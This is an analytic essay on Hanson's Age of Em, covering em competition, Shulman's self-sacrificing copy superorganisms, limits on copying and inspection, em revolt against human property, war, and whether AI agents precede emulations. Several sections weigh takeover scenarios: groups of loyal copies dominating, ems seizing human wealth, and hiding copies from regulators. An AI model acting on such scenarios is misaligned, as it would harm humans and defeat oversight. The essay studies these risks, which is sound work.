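In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind neglects the present task but can notice hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to others who build relationships, which love and sex can help with. Since these habits helped our ancestors compete, Hanson expects that repairing and reusing them will make more sense than starting again.

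This reply is most convincing for ems who stay in a job for years, such as managers and salespeople. It's weaker for spurs, which do most of the work. According to a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes from the book, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute. A spur that starts fresh and works for an hour without a break would be 6% less productive by the end, but only 3% less on average. It would have little time to benefit from friendships at work, and most of what it noticed while its mind wandered would be lost when it ended. A firm might therefore keep some ems fully human and edit the spurs that it copied from them.

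Even a small edit could spread. A commenter on Hanson's reply argued that any firm would want an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power, and that the researchers who made it could collect licence fees from the whole industry. That saving is about three times the gap Hanson expects between the best and second-best person at a task. A clan's position might then depend more on which edits it accepted than on which person it came from. Clans that refused all edits, as many people would probably want to, could lose their jobs to less talented clans that accepted them.

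Editing the workers would not be enough to create an economy that benefits no one, because somebody would still own the firms. Alexander largely accepts this in a follow-up, *Ascended Economy?*. He thinks humans should remain the ultimate owners and customers unless something goes wrong. This could happen if, for example, one firm turned steel into mining robots, another used the robots to mine more steel, and the two kept trading regardless of whether anyone else wanted either product. He doesn't know whether a whole economy could form such a loop, and he doesn't expect this future because he thinks superintelligent AI would probably arrive first.

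The loop seems physically possible, and it would grow faster than an economy with consumers. At the doubling times from *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, wealth would increase about 320-fold in ten years if its owners reinvested everything, and about 23-fold if they consumed a plausible share. An ascended economy might therefore arise without any accident. If a few automated funds or foundations never spent anything, their share of wealth would rise until most production served only further production. This would still benefit someone if the owners eventually spent the money, but the share held by owners who never did would keep growing.

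### Minds divided into modules

Bostrom goes further in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines that researchers learn to split the abilities of uploaded minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An upload might start by renting a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and eventually let another make decisions about its personal life. Some uploads would prefer to do these things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, but they would be less efficient and would lose out over time. The result could be an economy of intricate and highly intelligent systems with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom calls this the "mindless outsourcers" scenario.

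The argument assumes that specialised modules would be more efficient than whole minds. Bostrom admits that modules might work well only when closely fitted to one another, in which case bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind could survive. He sees no good reason to be confident of this. The argument also assumes that the resulting systems would not be conscious, and nobody knows how to test that.

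Hanson's claim that brains are too tangled for deep redesign is a better answer to Bostrom's scenario than to Alexander's, because Bostrom's researchers would have to take minds apart. In the mailing-list exchange *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) compared the brain to old financial programs that survive only as object code, the instructions a machine runs, without the source code that programmers can read. He argued that even with dozens of such programs to study, it would be very hard to work out a general one that did the same tasks.

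His critic in the exchange, Rafal Smigrodzki, answered that brains are already modular. With a few hundred electrodes and some software, researchers have bypassed several parts of the nervous system, including the spinal cord, and still moved a limb. Hanson thought this one result didn't show that the brain is more modular than most software. He made a similar point about consciousness in the comments on Caplan's first review, writing that we know of no "self-awareness" part of the brain that someone could remove while keeping the rest working.

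But outsourcing doesn't require anyone to cut up a brain. People use calculators for arithmetic, and an em could likewise hand over more and more of its work to ordinary software while its brain stayed whole. The difficulty of redesigning the brain would then preserve it, but would give no one a reason to keep paying for its hardware. An employer would compare the whole cost of running the em with the value of the few tasks it still did better than software. Hanson's better defence is that human abilities are useful in combination, but how true this is depends on the job and on how good the software is.

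### How long human minds would last

Part of Hanson's reply is that change is difficult. He told Horgan that ems would have mostly the same desires as humans, "even when those desires are no longer functional". In the chapter summaries, he says that ems are unlikely to lose any big human capacity completely, but may become less inclined towards art, sex or parenting. He expects the longest-lasting features to be those that support social life, embody shared standards, or exist in most mammals.

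In the reply to Alexander, Hanson says he is "not trying to offer any long term assurances" and defends only the claim that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive in the early em era. Even that era would give kilo-ems up to 2,000 subjective years to study their own minds, though they may learn less than this suggests because research also depends on hardware and money. Still, Hanson expects the era to end when somebody designs AI that outdoes ems altogether, and an economy capable of that would presumably develop ways to edit an em's attention sooner.

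Tom West, another commenter on Caplan's review, thought the knowledge might come before the ems, because he could not imagine anyone emulating a whole brain without first learning vastly more about how each part works. Hanson disagrees, since he thinks an emulation requires models of cells, not minds. West added that ems would give researchers an endless supply of subjects, which would help them even if Hanson is right about the first ems.

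In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson gives one reason why human-like minds might last longer. He argues that once software from human brains runs on the same hardware as other software, it may compete well with completely new kinds of software, because people have already built languages, firms and laws to suit it. But he still expects the descendants of human minds to "change a lot as they evolve over time". The advantage would also shrink if ems or other software rebuilt those institutions to suit themselves, which seems likely over many doublings.

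The human-like workers in Hanson's forecast could be a starting point for a long competition, but he gives little reason to expect that they would last to the end of it. The competition might continue without them, since subsistence wages and rapid growth do not require workers who fall in love or enjoy their work. The book's forecasts about clans, friendship and politics, however, mostly depend on such workers.

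### Whether such lives would be worth living

Hanson thinks that most em lives would be worth living, partly because productive people tend to be happier. Ems would be poor and work long hours, but they would not suffer hunger, sickness or grime, and most would be copies of people who like to work. He asks readers to try to see this world as its residents would before rejecting it, since past farmers might also have been horrified by how we live.

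Alexander accepts that most of these ems would be happy, and that this makes the em world hard to oppose if only welfare counts, as utilitarians hold. But he compares it to *Brave New World*, where people are also safe and well fed, and argues that we value other things besides material security. He would defend those other values even if they are arbitrary products of his own time.

Hanson answered that Alexander seemed to find value only in leisure, and that most of the people we admire are workaholics. His example was Alexander himself, who had a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and still found time to write long essays. This answers the complaint about long hours fairly well, but is less convincing about edits. Alexander could choose to stop writing, whereas an employer who controlled an em's reward centre might be able to make it enjoy anything. Caplan avoids the problem by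 doubting that ems would be conscious. He calls his scenario a great outcome, because humans would be rich and safe and the ems would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder.

The dispute also affects how long the arrangement might last. If selection or editing made ems content with whatever work they had, their approval would be poor evidence that their lives were good, and they would be unlikely to organise against the system. Resistance would have to come from humans, or from ems who had kept older tastes and were being outcompeted by those who had not.

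## Whether coordination, regulation or war would end the competition

Hanson's scenario holds only if nobody can make rivals stop competing. But a group of copies might cooperate well enough to take over, governments might agree to limit copying, or a revolt or war might destroy the laws the economy depends on. Hanson has answered critics on each of these possibilities, with mixed success.

### Copies that would end themselves for the group

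Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, thinks the competition could produce groups that end it. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) calls these groups *superorganisms*. Each is made up of related copies that act as one agent and will end their own lives for the group.

Like Hanson, Shulman expects copies of an em to do short jobs and then end. A clan that regularly saved an em's state could start each job from the moment when the em worked best, which Shulman thinks might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An em that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism wouldn't.

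Shulman expects larger gains from training. A superorganism could teach a million copies of one em in different ways, or make small changes to their software, then test them all and keep only the best as the template for the next round. Most software changes would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so few ems would agree to this unless they cared more about the group than about themselves. Some discoveries would work only on that particular mind, so rivals couldn't use them and the group's lead would grow.

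Selection favors groups that get even a little more work out of each computer. When pay barely covers the cost of hardware, such a group can outbid everyone else for computers, and ems who depend on wages can no longer afford to run. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily make up most of the population of an unregulated em economy.

They could also start from attitudes some people already have. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought they die. Other people would die for a cause, as soldiers do, especially if their copies could carry it on. Even an em who cared only about her own future would have a reason to make her copies loyal to each other. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both,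 she will want each to care about the other.

Copies of a loyal em start out loyal, but experience may change their loyalties. A superorganism could prevent this by ending each copy after a short period of work and replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state. Before staffing a whole army or police force from that state, it would test copies in staged situations and inspect their software.

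Such groups could do without some of the laws that firms need. A clan that finds a valuable training method has to stop its members from selling extra copies of themselves and driving down the price. An ordinary firm would rely on patents and courts, but members of a superorganism would hold back because they share its aims. Superorganisms would also be hard to police. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) note in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that threats against individuals may not deter members who are willing to die, so a state might have to threaten the group's goals or its creators. A group spread across several countries could survive a crackdown in any one of them.

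Shulman gives the example of a war between two powers. Either can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would face a 90% chance of death, but for a superorganism the loss is no worse than everyday deletion, because it can replace its members as it builds new hardware. Regaining its original population would take 3.3 doublings, or a little over three months at Hanson's pace of growth.

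The example depends on there being only two powers. If a third power of the same size stayed out of the war, the winner would end up with a tenth of that power's population, and would stay at a tenth if both then grew at the same rate. Unless the spoils were very large, a superorganism that cared about its long-run position should be more cautious than Shulman suggests.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He distinguishes a general claim, that evolution favours ever larger groups with shared values, from a more specific one, that ems would make such groups especially easy to create.

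Hanson disputes the general claim by pointing out that species and human organisations share values much more on small scales than on large ones. Members of a team or firm usually agree about more than members of a nation do. Values may also be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, whereas Hanson thinks Shulman imagines them as something like a small file that every part of a large mind can use with almost no effort. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of effort. Hanson adds that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly.

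Resetting ems would reduce innovation. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind. A group that keeps restarting a single version would have to use the em that is best on average, which may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has also long shaped people to be loyal team members, so making ems even more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

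Hanson also thinks that property, contracts and trade could provide most of Shulman's gains more cheaply. Before an em is copied, it can agree to the resources the copy will start with and to the copy's life ending when it can no longer pay to keep running. Farmers have long lived on similar terms, since they starved if their land didn't provide enough food. Ems would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from stealing or enslaving them, and applying the same rights within a clan would cost little more.

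He accepts that copies of the same trained em would coordinate a bit better than other workers, so em organisations might be somewhat larger than ours. But he sees no reason for this to lead to a single organisation that runs the world.

A commenter on the post made a point that supports Shulman's argument. A superorganism needs members who value the group's orders above their own lives, but they could disagree about everything else. Shared values alone are not enough, since a clan whose members all put themselves first has shared values but would not make a superorganism. If this is right, the group would have to test for and preserve only one attitude.

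Hanson and Shulman disagree less about ordinary business than they seem to. Hanson already expects clans to use spurs, share the cost of training and stop their members from undercutting one another, so clans could get many of the benefits Shulman describes without members who would die for the clan. Shulman would be right about business only if self-sacrifice brought some further gain, probably from risky experiments on copies, that exceeded what the group lost by resetting its members. That loss seems large in management or research, but small in guarding a building, where an employer wants the thousandth copy to behave exactly like the first.

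Hanson's argument depends on someone enforcing contracts. No court can make a hostile state honor an agreement, so property and trade are weaker substitutes for loyalty in war and diplomacy. Shulman's case therefore seems strongest for armies, police and treaty inspectors, and weaker for the firms in which selection is supposed to produce superorganisms. But a government could create loyal copies deliberately, without waiting for the market to select them.

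Keeping them loyal for long would be harder. If jobs change about as fast as the economy doubles, a template saved at the start of a two-year era would be badly out of date by the end, and each update could change its values. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states could examine later changes and veto them. This might slow the drift, although a mind from many subjective centuries earlier may not understand the changes it is approving.

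Uniformity also puts a clan of copies at risk. Bostrom and Shulman warn that somebody with an exact copy of a mind could experiment on it to find its psychological weaknesses, then exploit them across the entire clan. A superorganism whose members all restarted from the same state would be especially vulnerable.

### Limits on copying

Governments might instead try to end the competition by law. In his 2007 debate with Hughes, Hanson said the only way to keep em wages far above the cost of making ems would be to stop the vast majority of them from ever existing. This would require population controls "far more Draconian than those in China today". Even then, clans would compete for the permitted places. To prevent selection as well, a government would have to severely limit how many copies anyone could make of each em.

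Hughes wanted a basic income, and "strong regulatory action" to slow the transition if the economy started doubling every couple of weeks, because he thought such rapid change would be dangerous and undemocratic. He did not explicitly ask for a limit on copying. But as Bostrom and Shulman point out, a universal income becomes unaffordable if people can create any number of new recipients, so a government that wanted one would soon have to regulate copying.

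A limit in one country could move the em economy to another. Hanson told io9 that a minimum wage would handicap any jurisdiction that had one. If most governments were cautious about the first ems, the em economy would grow in the few places that were not, and these "would soon dominate the world".

How soon a place that allows unlimited copying would overtake the rest of the world depends on how fast its output doubles. Suppose it starts with 1% of world output and the rest of the world keeps growing at today's rate. If its output doubles every month, it will overtake everyone else combined in under seven months. If it doubles every year, which is closer to the estimates from the input-output tables, this will take about seven years. Governments have negotiated arms treaties in less than seven years, but seven months would leave them little time to act.

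Enforcement would also be difficult within a country, since employers could save money by running hidden copies. In 1994, Hanson thought that people might be able to hide copies even under a world government, perhaps with the help of cryptography. In his chapter summaries for the book, he writes that strong global coordination could limit copying but would need strong surveillance, "which is hard to manage".

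However, large amounts of hardware are hard to hide. Hanson told io9 that em cities would be huge, tall and hot, with cooling pipes taking up about half their volume. Large data centres today already use as much electricity as a town, and only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. A limit on total hardware should therefore be much easier to check than a minimum wage, because a building full of well-paid ems would look the same from outside as one full of unpaid copies, or one used only for other computing, such as weather forecasting.

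Small operations could be hard to find. The tiny 16-watt em in Hanson's 1994 essay depends on computers built from minute mechanical parts. If people could build them, and energy use is proportional to speed, 10,000 such ems slowed to human speed would use about 600 watts, less than an electric kettle. After 20 doublings, the operation would have about 10 billion ems and use more than 600 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. Cheats could therefore make money in secret, but they could hardly take over the economy without being noticed. The first em hardware would probably use far more energy than Hanson's tiny computers, so even small operations would be easier to find.

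Inspectors could also examine what computers are running. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a digital mind, including private computers. They describe an inspector, itself a digital mind whose source code everyone could check, that has full access to a computer, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories of everything else. In Hanson's book, police spurs similarly study private information and report only violations of the law. So ems would make surveillance easier as well as more necessary, and "hard to manage" seems too pessimistic unless cryptography helps cheats more than it helps inspectors.

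Shulman suggests how rival states could use such inspectors even if they didn't trust each other. Each state's ruling group would supply copies for joint teams that would inspect every participating state's territory. Any inspector could raise the alarm on its own. Messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide codes in them, and inspectors would be reset regularly so that they couldn't take military secrets home. If enough groups joined, they could form what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a single authority that no rival can challenge.

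Shulman thinks that ems would have good reason to want limits on competition, which could otherwise force everyone to accept changes to their minds that made them more productive but risked insanity or new values. But he also says that the methods used to enforce those limits could enforce either a liberal constitution or an appalling and permanent totalitarianism. Enforcement might also take a lot of hardware. Shulman mentions having one watcher for each em being watched, which would take half of all the hardware that runs ems if they all ran at the same speed. Random checks would take much less.

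Getting states to agree therefore looks harder than catching those that break the agreement. Em and human workers might both want a limit on copying, since copying lowers their pay. People who own a lot of capital would gain from cheap labour and would probably resist a limit, as would a state that expected to win the race. Supporters would also have to act before places that allowed copying became too powerful to coerce. Bostrom and Shulman add that better coordination could work against regulation, because companies could use it to form stronger cartels.

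In 1994, Hanson advised politicians to tax ems and their copies instead of banning them, and to give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He expected the tax to slow the growth of total wealth, but wealth would still grow faster than without ems. A tax should also be easier to enforce. In his later example, where hardware costs $1 a year and the minimum wage is $100, an employer who cheats saves $99 per worker. With a 50% tax on the hardware instead, cheating would save only 50 cents. But a tax that size would do little to raise pay or stop clans from competing. Hanson also warned that especially heavy taxes might be unwise, because they could give ems a reason to revolt.

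### Why ems might leave humans alone

An em revolt would presumably begin with ems refusing to repay their loans and seizing other people's capital. Hanson's 1994 essay compares this to today's children refusing to pay for Social Security, or to short people killing everyone tall. Short people could perhaps do this if they organised, but they know that blond people might be the next target, and some of their close friends are tall.

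Hanson observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations or segregated classes, so he thought the best way to keep the peace was to let ems live and work with ordinary people and have both groups lend and sell through the same institutions. He advised against banishing ems to space, the seas or "the attic", and against treating them as property.

The book makes a similar argument about retirement. In a passage that Caplan quotes in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on his site Bet On It, Hanson says we don't kill retirees and take their possessions partly because this would threaten the legal and financial systems we all rely on. Another reason is that we have personal ties to them. He concedes that ems, unlike today's workers, do not expect to join the group they would be robbing, but says they do expect to become em retirees,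 who would be vulnerable in similar ways. Slate Star Codex compares these retirees to members of AARP, the American lobby for older people, and suggests they might gain enough political power to protect everyone who is slow and rich.

But Hanson's scenario makes friendship between humans and ems difficult. According to the book, humans "live far from the em cities". A one-minute conversation with a human would take nearly 17 hours of a kilo-em's time, and Hanson told io9 that most ems would find such conversations excruciating. By the standards of his 1994 essay, such separation makes violence more likely. Preventing it would depend mostly on shared institutions. In an Overcoming Bias post about a review by the sociologist Steve Fuller, Hanson said he imagined humans and ems sharing financial, legal and political institutions, as retirees and workers do now.

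Em retirees would be a better link between the two groups, since they could run at human speed and have relatives in working clans. But they might have few votes. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly. A candidate might be able to win by making more supporters. He considers it feasible to give votes in proportion to speed. Under that rule, a kilo-em would have as many votes as 1,000 humans, or as a million retirees running at a thousandth of human speed. Eight billion humans would have the same weight as eight million kilo-ems, in a world that might contain trillions of ems. Humans and slow retirees would therefore have to rely on money for influence.

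Much of their money would be in firms that lend to ems, so it would be safe only if ems kept repaying. Hanson suggested that lenders could refuse credit to any em whose copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole clan at once. This should discourage a single clan from defaulting, but it would work less well if most clans defaulted together, especially once they were rich enough to lend to each other.

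Over time, humans would also matter less as investors. Hanson expects their total wealth to rise quickly while their share of the world's wealth falls. That smaller share would leave ems with less to gain by robbing humans, but also less to lose.

The best protection for human property may be ems' fear that their own property would be seized next. But this works only if there is no obvious place to stop, and having a biological body is a very clear dividing line. Ems might take what humans owned and still respect each other's property. This would be harder if the same funds held both groups' savings, because an attack on human owners would then hurt em owners too, which supports Hanson's advice to mix institutions early. However, people would have to make these arrangements in advance, and an em economy would not necessarily produce them.

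### One seizure or war in two thousand years

Caplan's argument that small risks add up over em generations also applies to property. He gives the example of a 0.5% chance per generation that ems expropriate humanity, which he says comes to around 40% per calendar year. This implies about 100 generations a year. If there were 40 generations a year, each lasting 25 subjective years, the chance would be 18%. The table uses this slower pace and assumes a constant risk. The last column applies only if a similar society continued long after Hanson expects the em era to end.

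| Chance of a seizure per em generation | Chance within two calendar years | Chance within 30 calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 70% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 11% |

For a person to have a 90% chance of keeping their property for 30 years, seizures would have to happen no more than about once every 280,000 subjective years on average, which is roughly as long as our species has existed. Bostrom and Shulman similarly conclude, without giving numbers, that humans would need an "ultra-stable peace".

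Hanson replied that Caplan had read him as more reassuring than he could be. He had written only of "a reasonable hope" that humans would become the retirees of the em world, and even if they survived the year or two of the em era, he could say little about what came next. In a 2016 rejoinder on Econlib, Caplan said that his own argument implied humans were likely to be wiped out within a year, and asked where it was wrong. One answer is that a 40% chance of losing their property does not make humans likely to lose their lives. Another is that the 0.5% is only an example. The risk might fall as institutions aged and ems got used to living under them, and it might not depend on subjective time at all. Still, Hanson's reply does not refute the main point, that a protection that works well for us could fail quickly in an em economy.

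Hanson expects poverty to make ems more warlike and age to make them less so. Because most ems would live in a few big cities, he expects fewer small wars but more big ones. Soldiers with recent backups would not need to fear death, but ems would still fear the destruction of war. In 1994, he saw no clear military consequences beyond cheaper soldiers and the general dangers of rapid change, since one can't infer from cheap labour whether attack or defence would be easier.

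Bostrom and Shulman give reasons why attack might become more tempting. Killing a country's human population destroys its economy, but an attacker who seized another country's computers could replace the ems on them with its own and keep the economy running. If many cities used the same software, a single flaw might expose them all. Attackers might also be hard to identify, which would make them harder to deter with threats of retaliation. If much of a state's wealth consisted of trained minds, a thief could do enormous damage just by copying them.

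A single war of this kind could end the arrangement for humans and retired ems, but it would not necessarily end the competition. The surviving clans could load their backups onto whatever hardware was left and start competing again, perhaps under laws that no longer recognised human property.

The competition would be more likely to end if one power gained control of everything. Bostrom and Shulman think that in a rivalry over resources in space, a race to outgrow rivals may be more likely than an immediate attack, because coercion becomes easy once one side is overwhelmingly stronger. Small differences in growth rates would matter a great deal in an em economy. If two powers started equal, and one doubled every month while the other doubled every five weeks, the faster one would be almost nine times as large after two years. The slower power could see this coming and might attack while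 the two were still evenly matched.

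## From brain emulations to AI workers

The arguments about revolt and war, like most of Hanson's scenario, assume that ems arrive before other AI can do most jobs. If AI workers come first, employers may never need ems in large numbers. The parts of the scenario that depend on workers being copies of people might then not apply.

### Why Hanson expected emulations first

In his chapter summaries, Hanson expects other AI to be "less than halfway to human level" when ems arrive, so that em labour is in high demand for a substantial time. He based this on an informal poll of experienced AI researchers he met, who typically said that their own field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in the past twenty years.

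At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries, the same range Hanson used to estimate the length of the em era. If ems arrive in a century, other AI would by then have covered only another 25 to 50% of the distance.

Alexander's 2016 review on Slate Star Codex gives Hanson's figure as 400 years or more, which fits only the lowest answer, but Alexander's objections don't depend on that. Published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers generally put human-level AI less than 50 years away. Hanson knew of these surveys but preferred his own conversations. Yet as far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked any neuroscientists when brain scanning and modelling would be ready, and had based his guess of about a century on a few articles by enthusiasts.

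Alexander also doubted that progress would stay so slow as the field got more money. Hanson had cited a study to show that extra research funding usually brings much less than a proportional gain. Alexander found that the study covered only government funding of crop research. He thought private funding usually had a much larger effect.

His last objection was that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. Cars don't have mechanical muscles, and the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings. These examples are only suggestive, because Hanson's case was that copying a mind takes less understanding than designing one. But attempts to copy brains were also going badly. In 2016 researchers were still struggling to make a simulated worm wriggle, and a $1.3 billion project to simulate a small part of a rat's brain had become a famous failure.

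Alexander was right about the poll. One problem seems to be that each researcher answered for a single specialty, while most progress since then has come from general models that improved at many specialties at once.

### Where brain emulation stands

Emulation research has advanced a lot since 2016, mostly in mapping. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Recording of brain activity has improved more slowly. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. They usually last minutes or hours and are too slow to catch every signal.

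In September 2026, the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents the map for general readers. According to the Chinese news report *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (新智元, 2026), the map has 166,700 neurons and took ten years to make, with 44 person-years of checking by hand. At the same effort per neuron, checking a human brain would take about 23 million person-years.

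Software is quickly reducing that effort. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for human checking alone. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million, thanks to better microscopy, coloured labels for individual neurons and an AI tool for tracing them. But so far, the largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain. The largest human sample is the same size, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

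A map is also much less than an emulation. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. Its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* disputes that claim, as does *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from Carboncopies, a foundation that supports brain emulation. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons. It controls the body through a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain, and the team set by hand how strongly each signal affects movement. Separate software, trained to imitate walking flies, moves the legs. The virtual fly's vision has little effect on its behavior, and the model largely leaves out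 learning, hormones and states such as hunger.

The lack of learning matters most for Hanson's scenario. His comparison with moving an old program to a new computer works best if the old machine stays the same while the program runs, but a brain rewires itself as it thinks. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes how neurons signal over milliseconds, which scientists understand fairly well, from how their connections change over hours and days, which scientists don't. Most demonstrations leave out these changes. The memo estimates that a human emulation with frozen connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. It could hardly finish an hour-long task, let alone learn a trade.

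According to the memo, if researchers got the rules of learning slightly wrong, the emulation might resemble someone who had taken a drug for years, recognisably similar but with altered moods and habits of learning. An employer might accept that, but the person who agreed to the scan, which destroys the brain, might not.

Nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips (GPUs), but they had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse scan, and the model ran at 1/120 of real speed. Schons thinks the first human brain on a computer is likely in the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees,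 could arrive within the decade.

### What AI agents already do

AI agents, meanwhile, already do a good deal of skilled work. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a pair of posts on how the company's own researchers use AI, covers tasks that would take a person several hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates of how often agents finished without human help:

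| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures don't isolate improvements in the models. Success rates ranged from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Evaluators outside OpenAI have seen rapid progress too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

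Agents have not replaced OpenAI's researchers. In the September edition, OpenAI reported that people still set priorities and judge results, and that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. But in the same post, it also reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation. By contrast, nobody has yet emulated even a mouse brain.

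The order Hanson assumed has not held. AI is doing paid work across many occupations, and human emulation is probably still decades away.

Hanson's more recent defence of the scenario allows AI to come before ems, provided it leaves enough jobs for ems to earn, say, a tenth of world income when they arrive. That is possible, but ems would have to compete with AI workers on price. The memo estimates that running one human emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 chips of the kind used for AI in 2023. With 20,000 chips, each rented at an assumed $2 an hour, an eight-hour day would cost $320,000. By comparison, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. A kilo-em would need 20 million such chips, half of the world supply that the memo projects for the end of 2026.

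Cheaper hardware could close this gap. If prices halved every two years, as in Hanson's 2001 model, the em's day would cost $2,400 after about 14 years, which may be before anyone can scan a brain. But AI workers would presumably get cheaper too.

The memo's figures also raise a problem for slow retirement. The chips are needed mainly to hold the brain's state in memory, so an em running at half of human speed on this hardware would cost almost as much as one at full speed. A retiree could live cheaply only by moving to slower, much less expensive memory.

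### Emulation as a step towards other AI

Even if ems had come first, they might not have stayed ahead for long. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that emulation "is not a stable state". If human researchers can design general AI, emulated ones can do it faster. They could also improve their own minds by copying and testing them, as Shulman expects superorganisms to do. An em economy would therefore develop some other kind of AI unless something stopped the research.

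Hanson agrees that this would end the em era, and differs mainly on how long it would take. Salamon saw an advantage in the extra thinking time. If one country were four years ahead of its rivals and could run ems at 1,000 times human speed, it would have 4,000 subjective years to work on making AI safe. This assumes the work needs only thought, but much of it might need experiments on large computers, which would not run any faster for the ems.

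Salamon also worried that work on emulation could speed up other AI before any em existed, since better hardware, brain imaging and models of neurons would help people build brain-like AI. So far this effect looks small. The 2026 memo estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation would bring general AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress.

AI is mostly helping brain emulation, rather than the other way round. AI tracing tools have made brain maps far cheaper. In September 2026, according to 新智元, a graduate student at Georgia Tech connected the new fly map to a fly in Minecraft two days after the map was published, with help only from GPT-6 Astra. Even with advanced AI, the memo estimates that a human emulation would still take at least about a year after general AI arrives, because laboratories would have to grow neurons, test the method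 on mice, and physically slice and image a whole brain. AI workers may therefore end up building ems, for reasons that have little to do with a shortage of labour.

### Copies, prices and speed

If the first copyable workers are not ems, each part of Hanson's scenario has to be checked separately. Cheap copying applies fully to AI models, because a trained model is a file and every copy has all of its training. Companies even use agents that resemble spurs. Each agent starts from the model's saved state, may launch other agents to handle parts of the job, and stops when the job is finished. As with a spur, most of what the agent learned is lost unless it leaves notes.

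AI workers may be even cheaper to copy than ems. Each em's connections change as it lives, so each needs its own memory. Many AI agents can share one stored copy of a model, because using the model doesn't change it.

The evidence is mixed on whether prices fall close to running costs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published figures in early 2025 for one day of running its models. Renting the chips would have cost about $87,000, and selling all the output at the list price of its R1 model would have brought in about $562,000. That is about 6.5 times the running cost, while Hanson expected a factor of four for ems. DeepSeek's real income was much lower because it gave away or discounted much of the output. It also let anyone download the models, so other companies could run them and charge less.

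Prices for a given level of AI ability have fallen fast. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that they were dropping by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Running costs have fallen too, so falling prices alone don't show how much of the price is profit.

Hanson's claim that most differences in pay between jobs would disappear fits better. Developers usually charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, at the same rate for drafting a merger agreement as for sorting invoices. Harder jobs cost more only because they take more computing, much as Restrepo's model predicts.

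Speed carries over less well from ems to AI agents. Extra processors make an em faster, but they speed up a single AI agent only to a point. Today's language models mostly write one small piece of text at a time, each depending on those before it. Agents read and write much faster than people, but an employer can't make one think 1,000 times faster just by paying for more hardware. Companies instead run many agents at once, and OpenAI reports that more of its researchers now have four or more working at the same time.

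It is also unclear whether subjective time means anything for an AI worker. Hanson can reason about an em's career, habits and loyalties from the years it lives through. An agent that finishes a day's work in an hour and then stops has no comparable history. Arguments that rely on thousands of years of em experience therefore need another measure, such as tasks completed or new models released, to apply to AI workers.

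### Model families, clans and retirement

The closest thing to a clan among AI workers is perhaps a model family, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. This comparison is not Hanson's, and it is loose because members of a clan share a childhood and a personality, while two models in the same family may share little besides a developer and some training methods.

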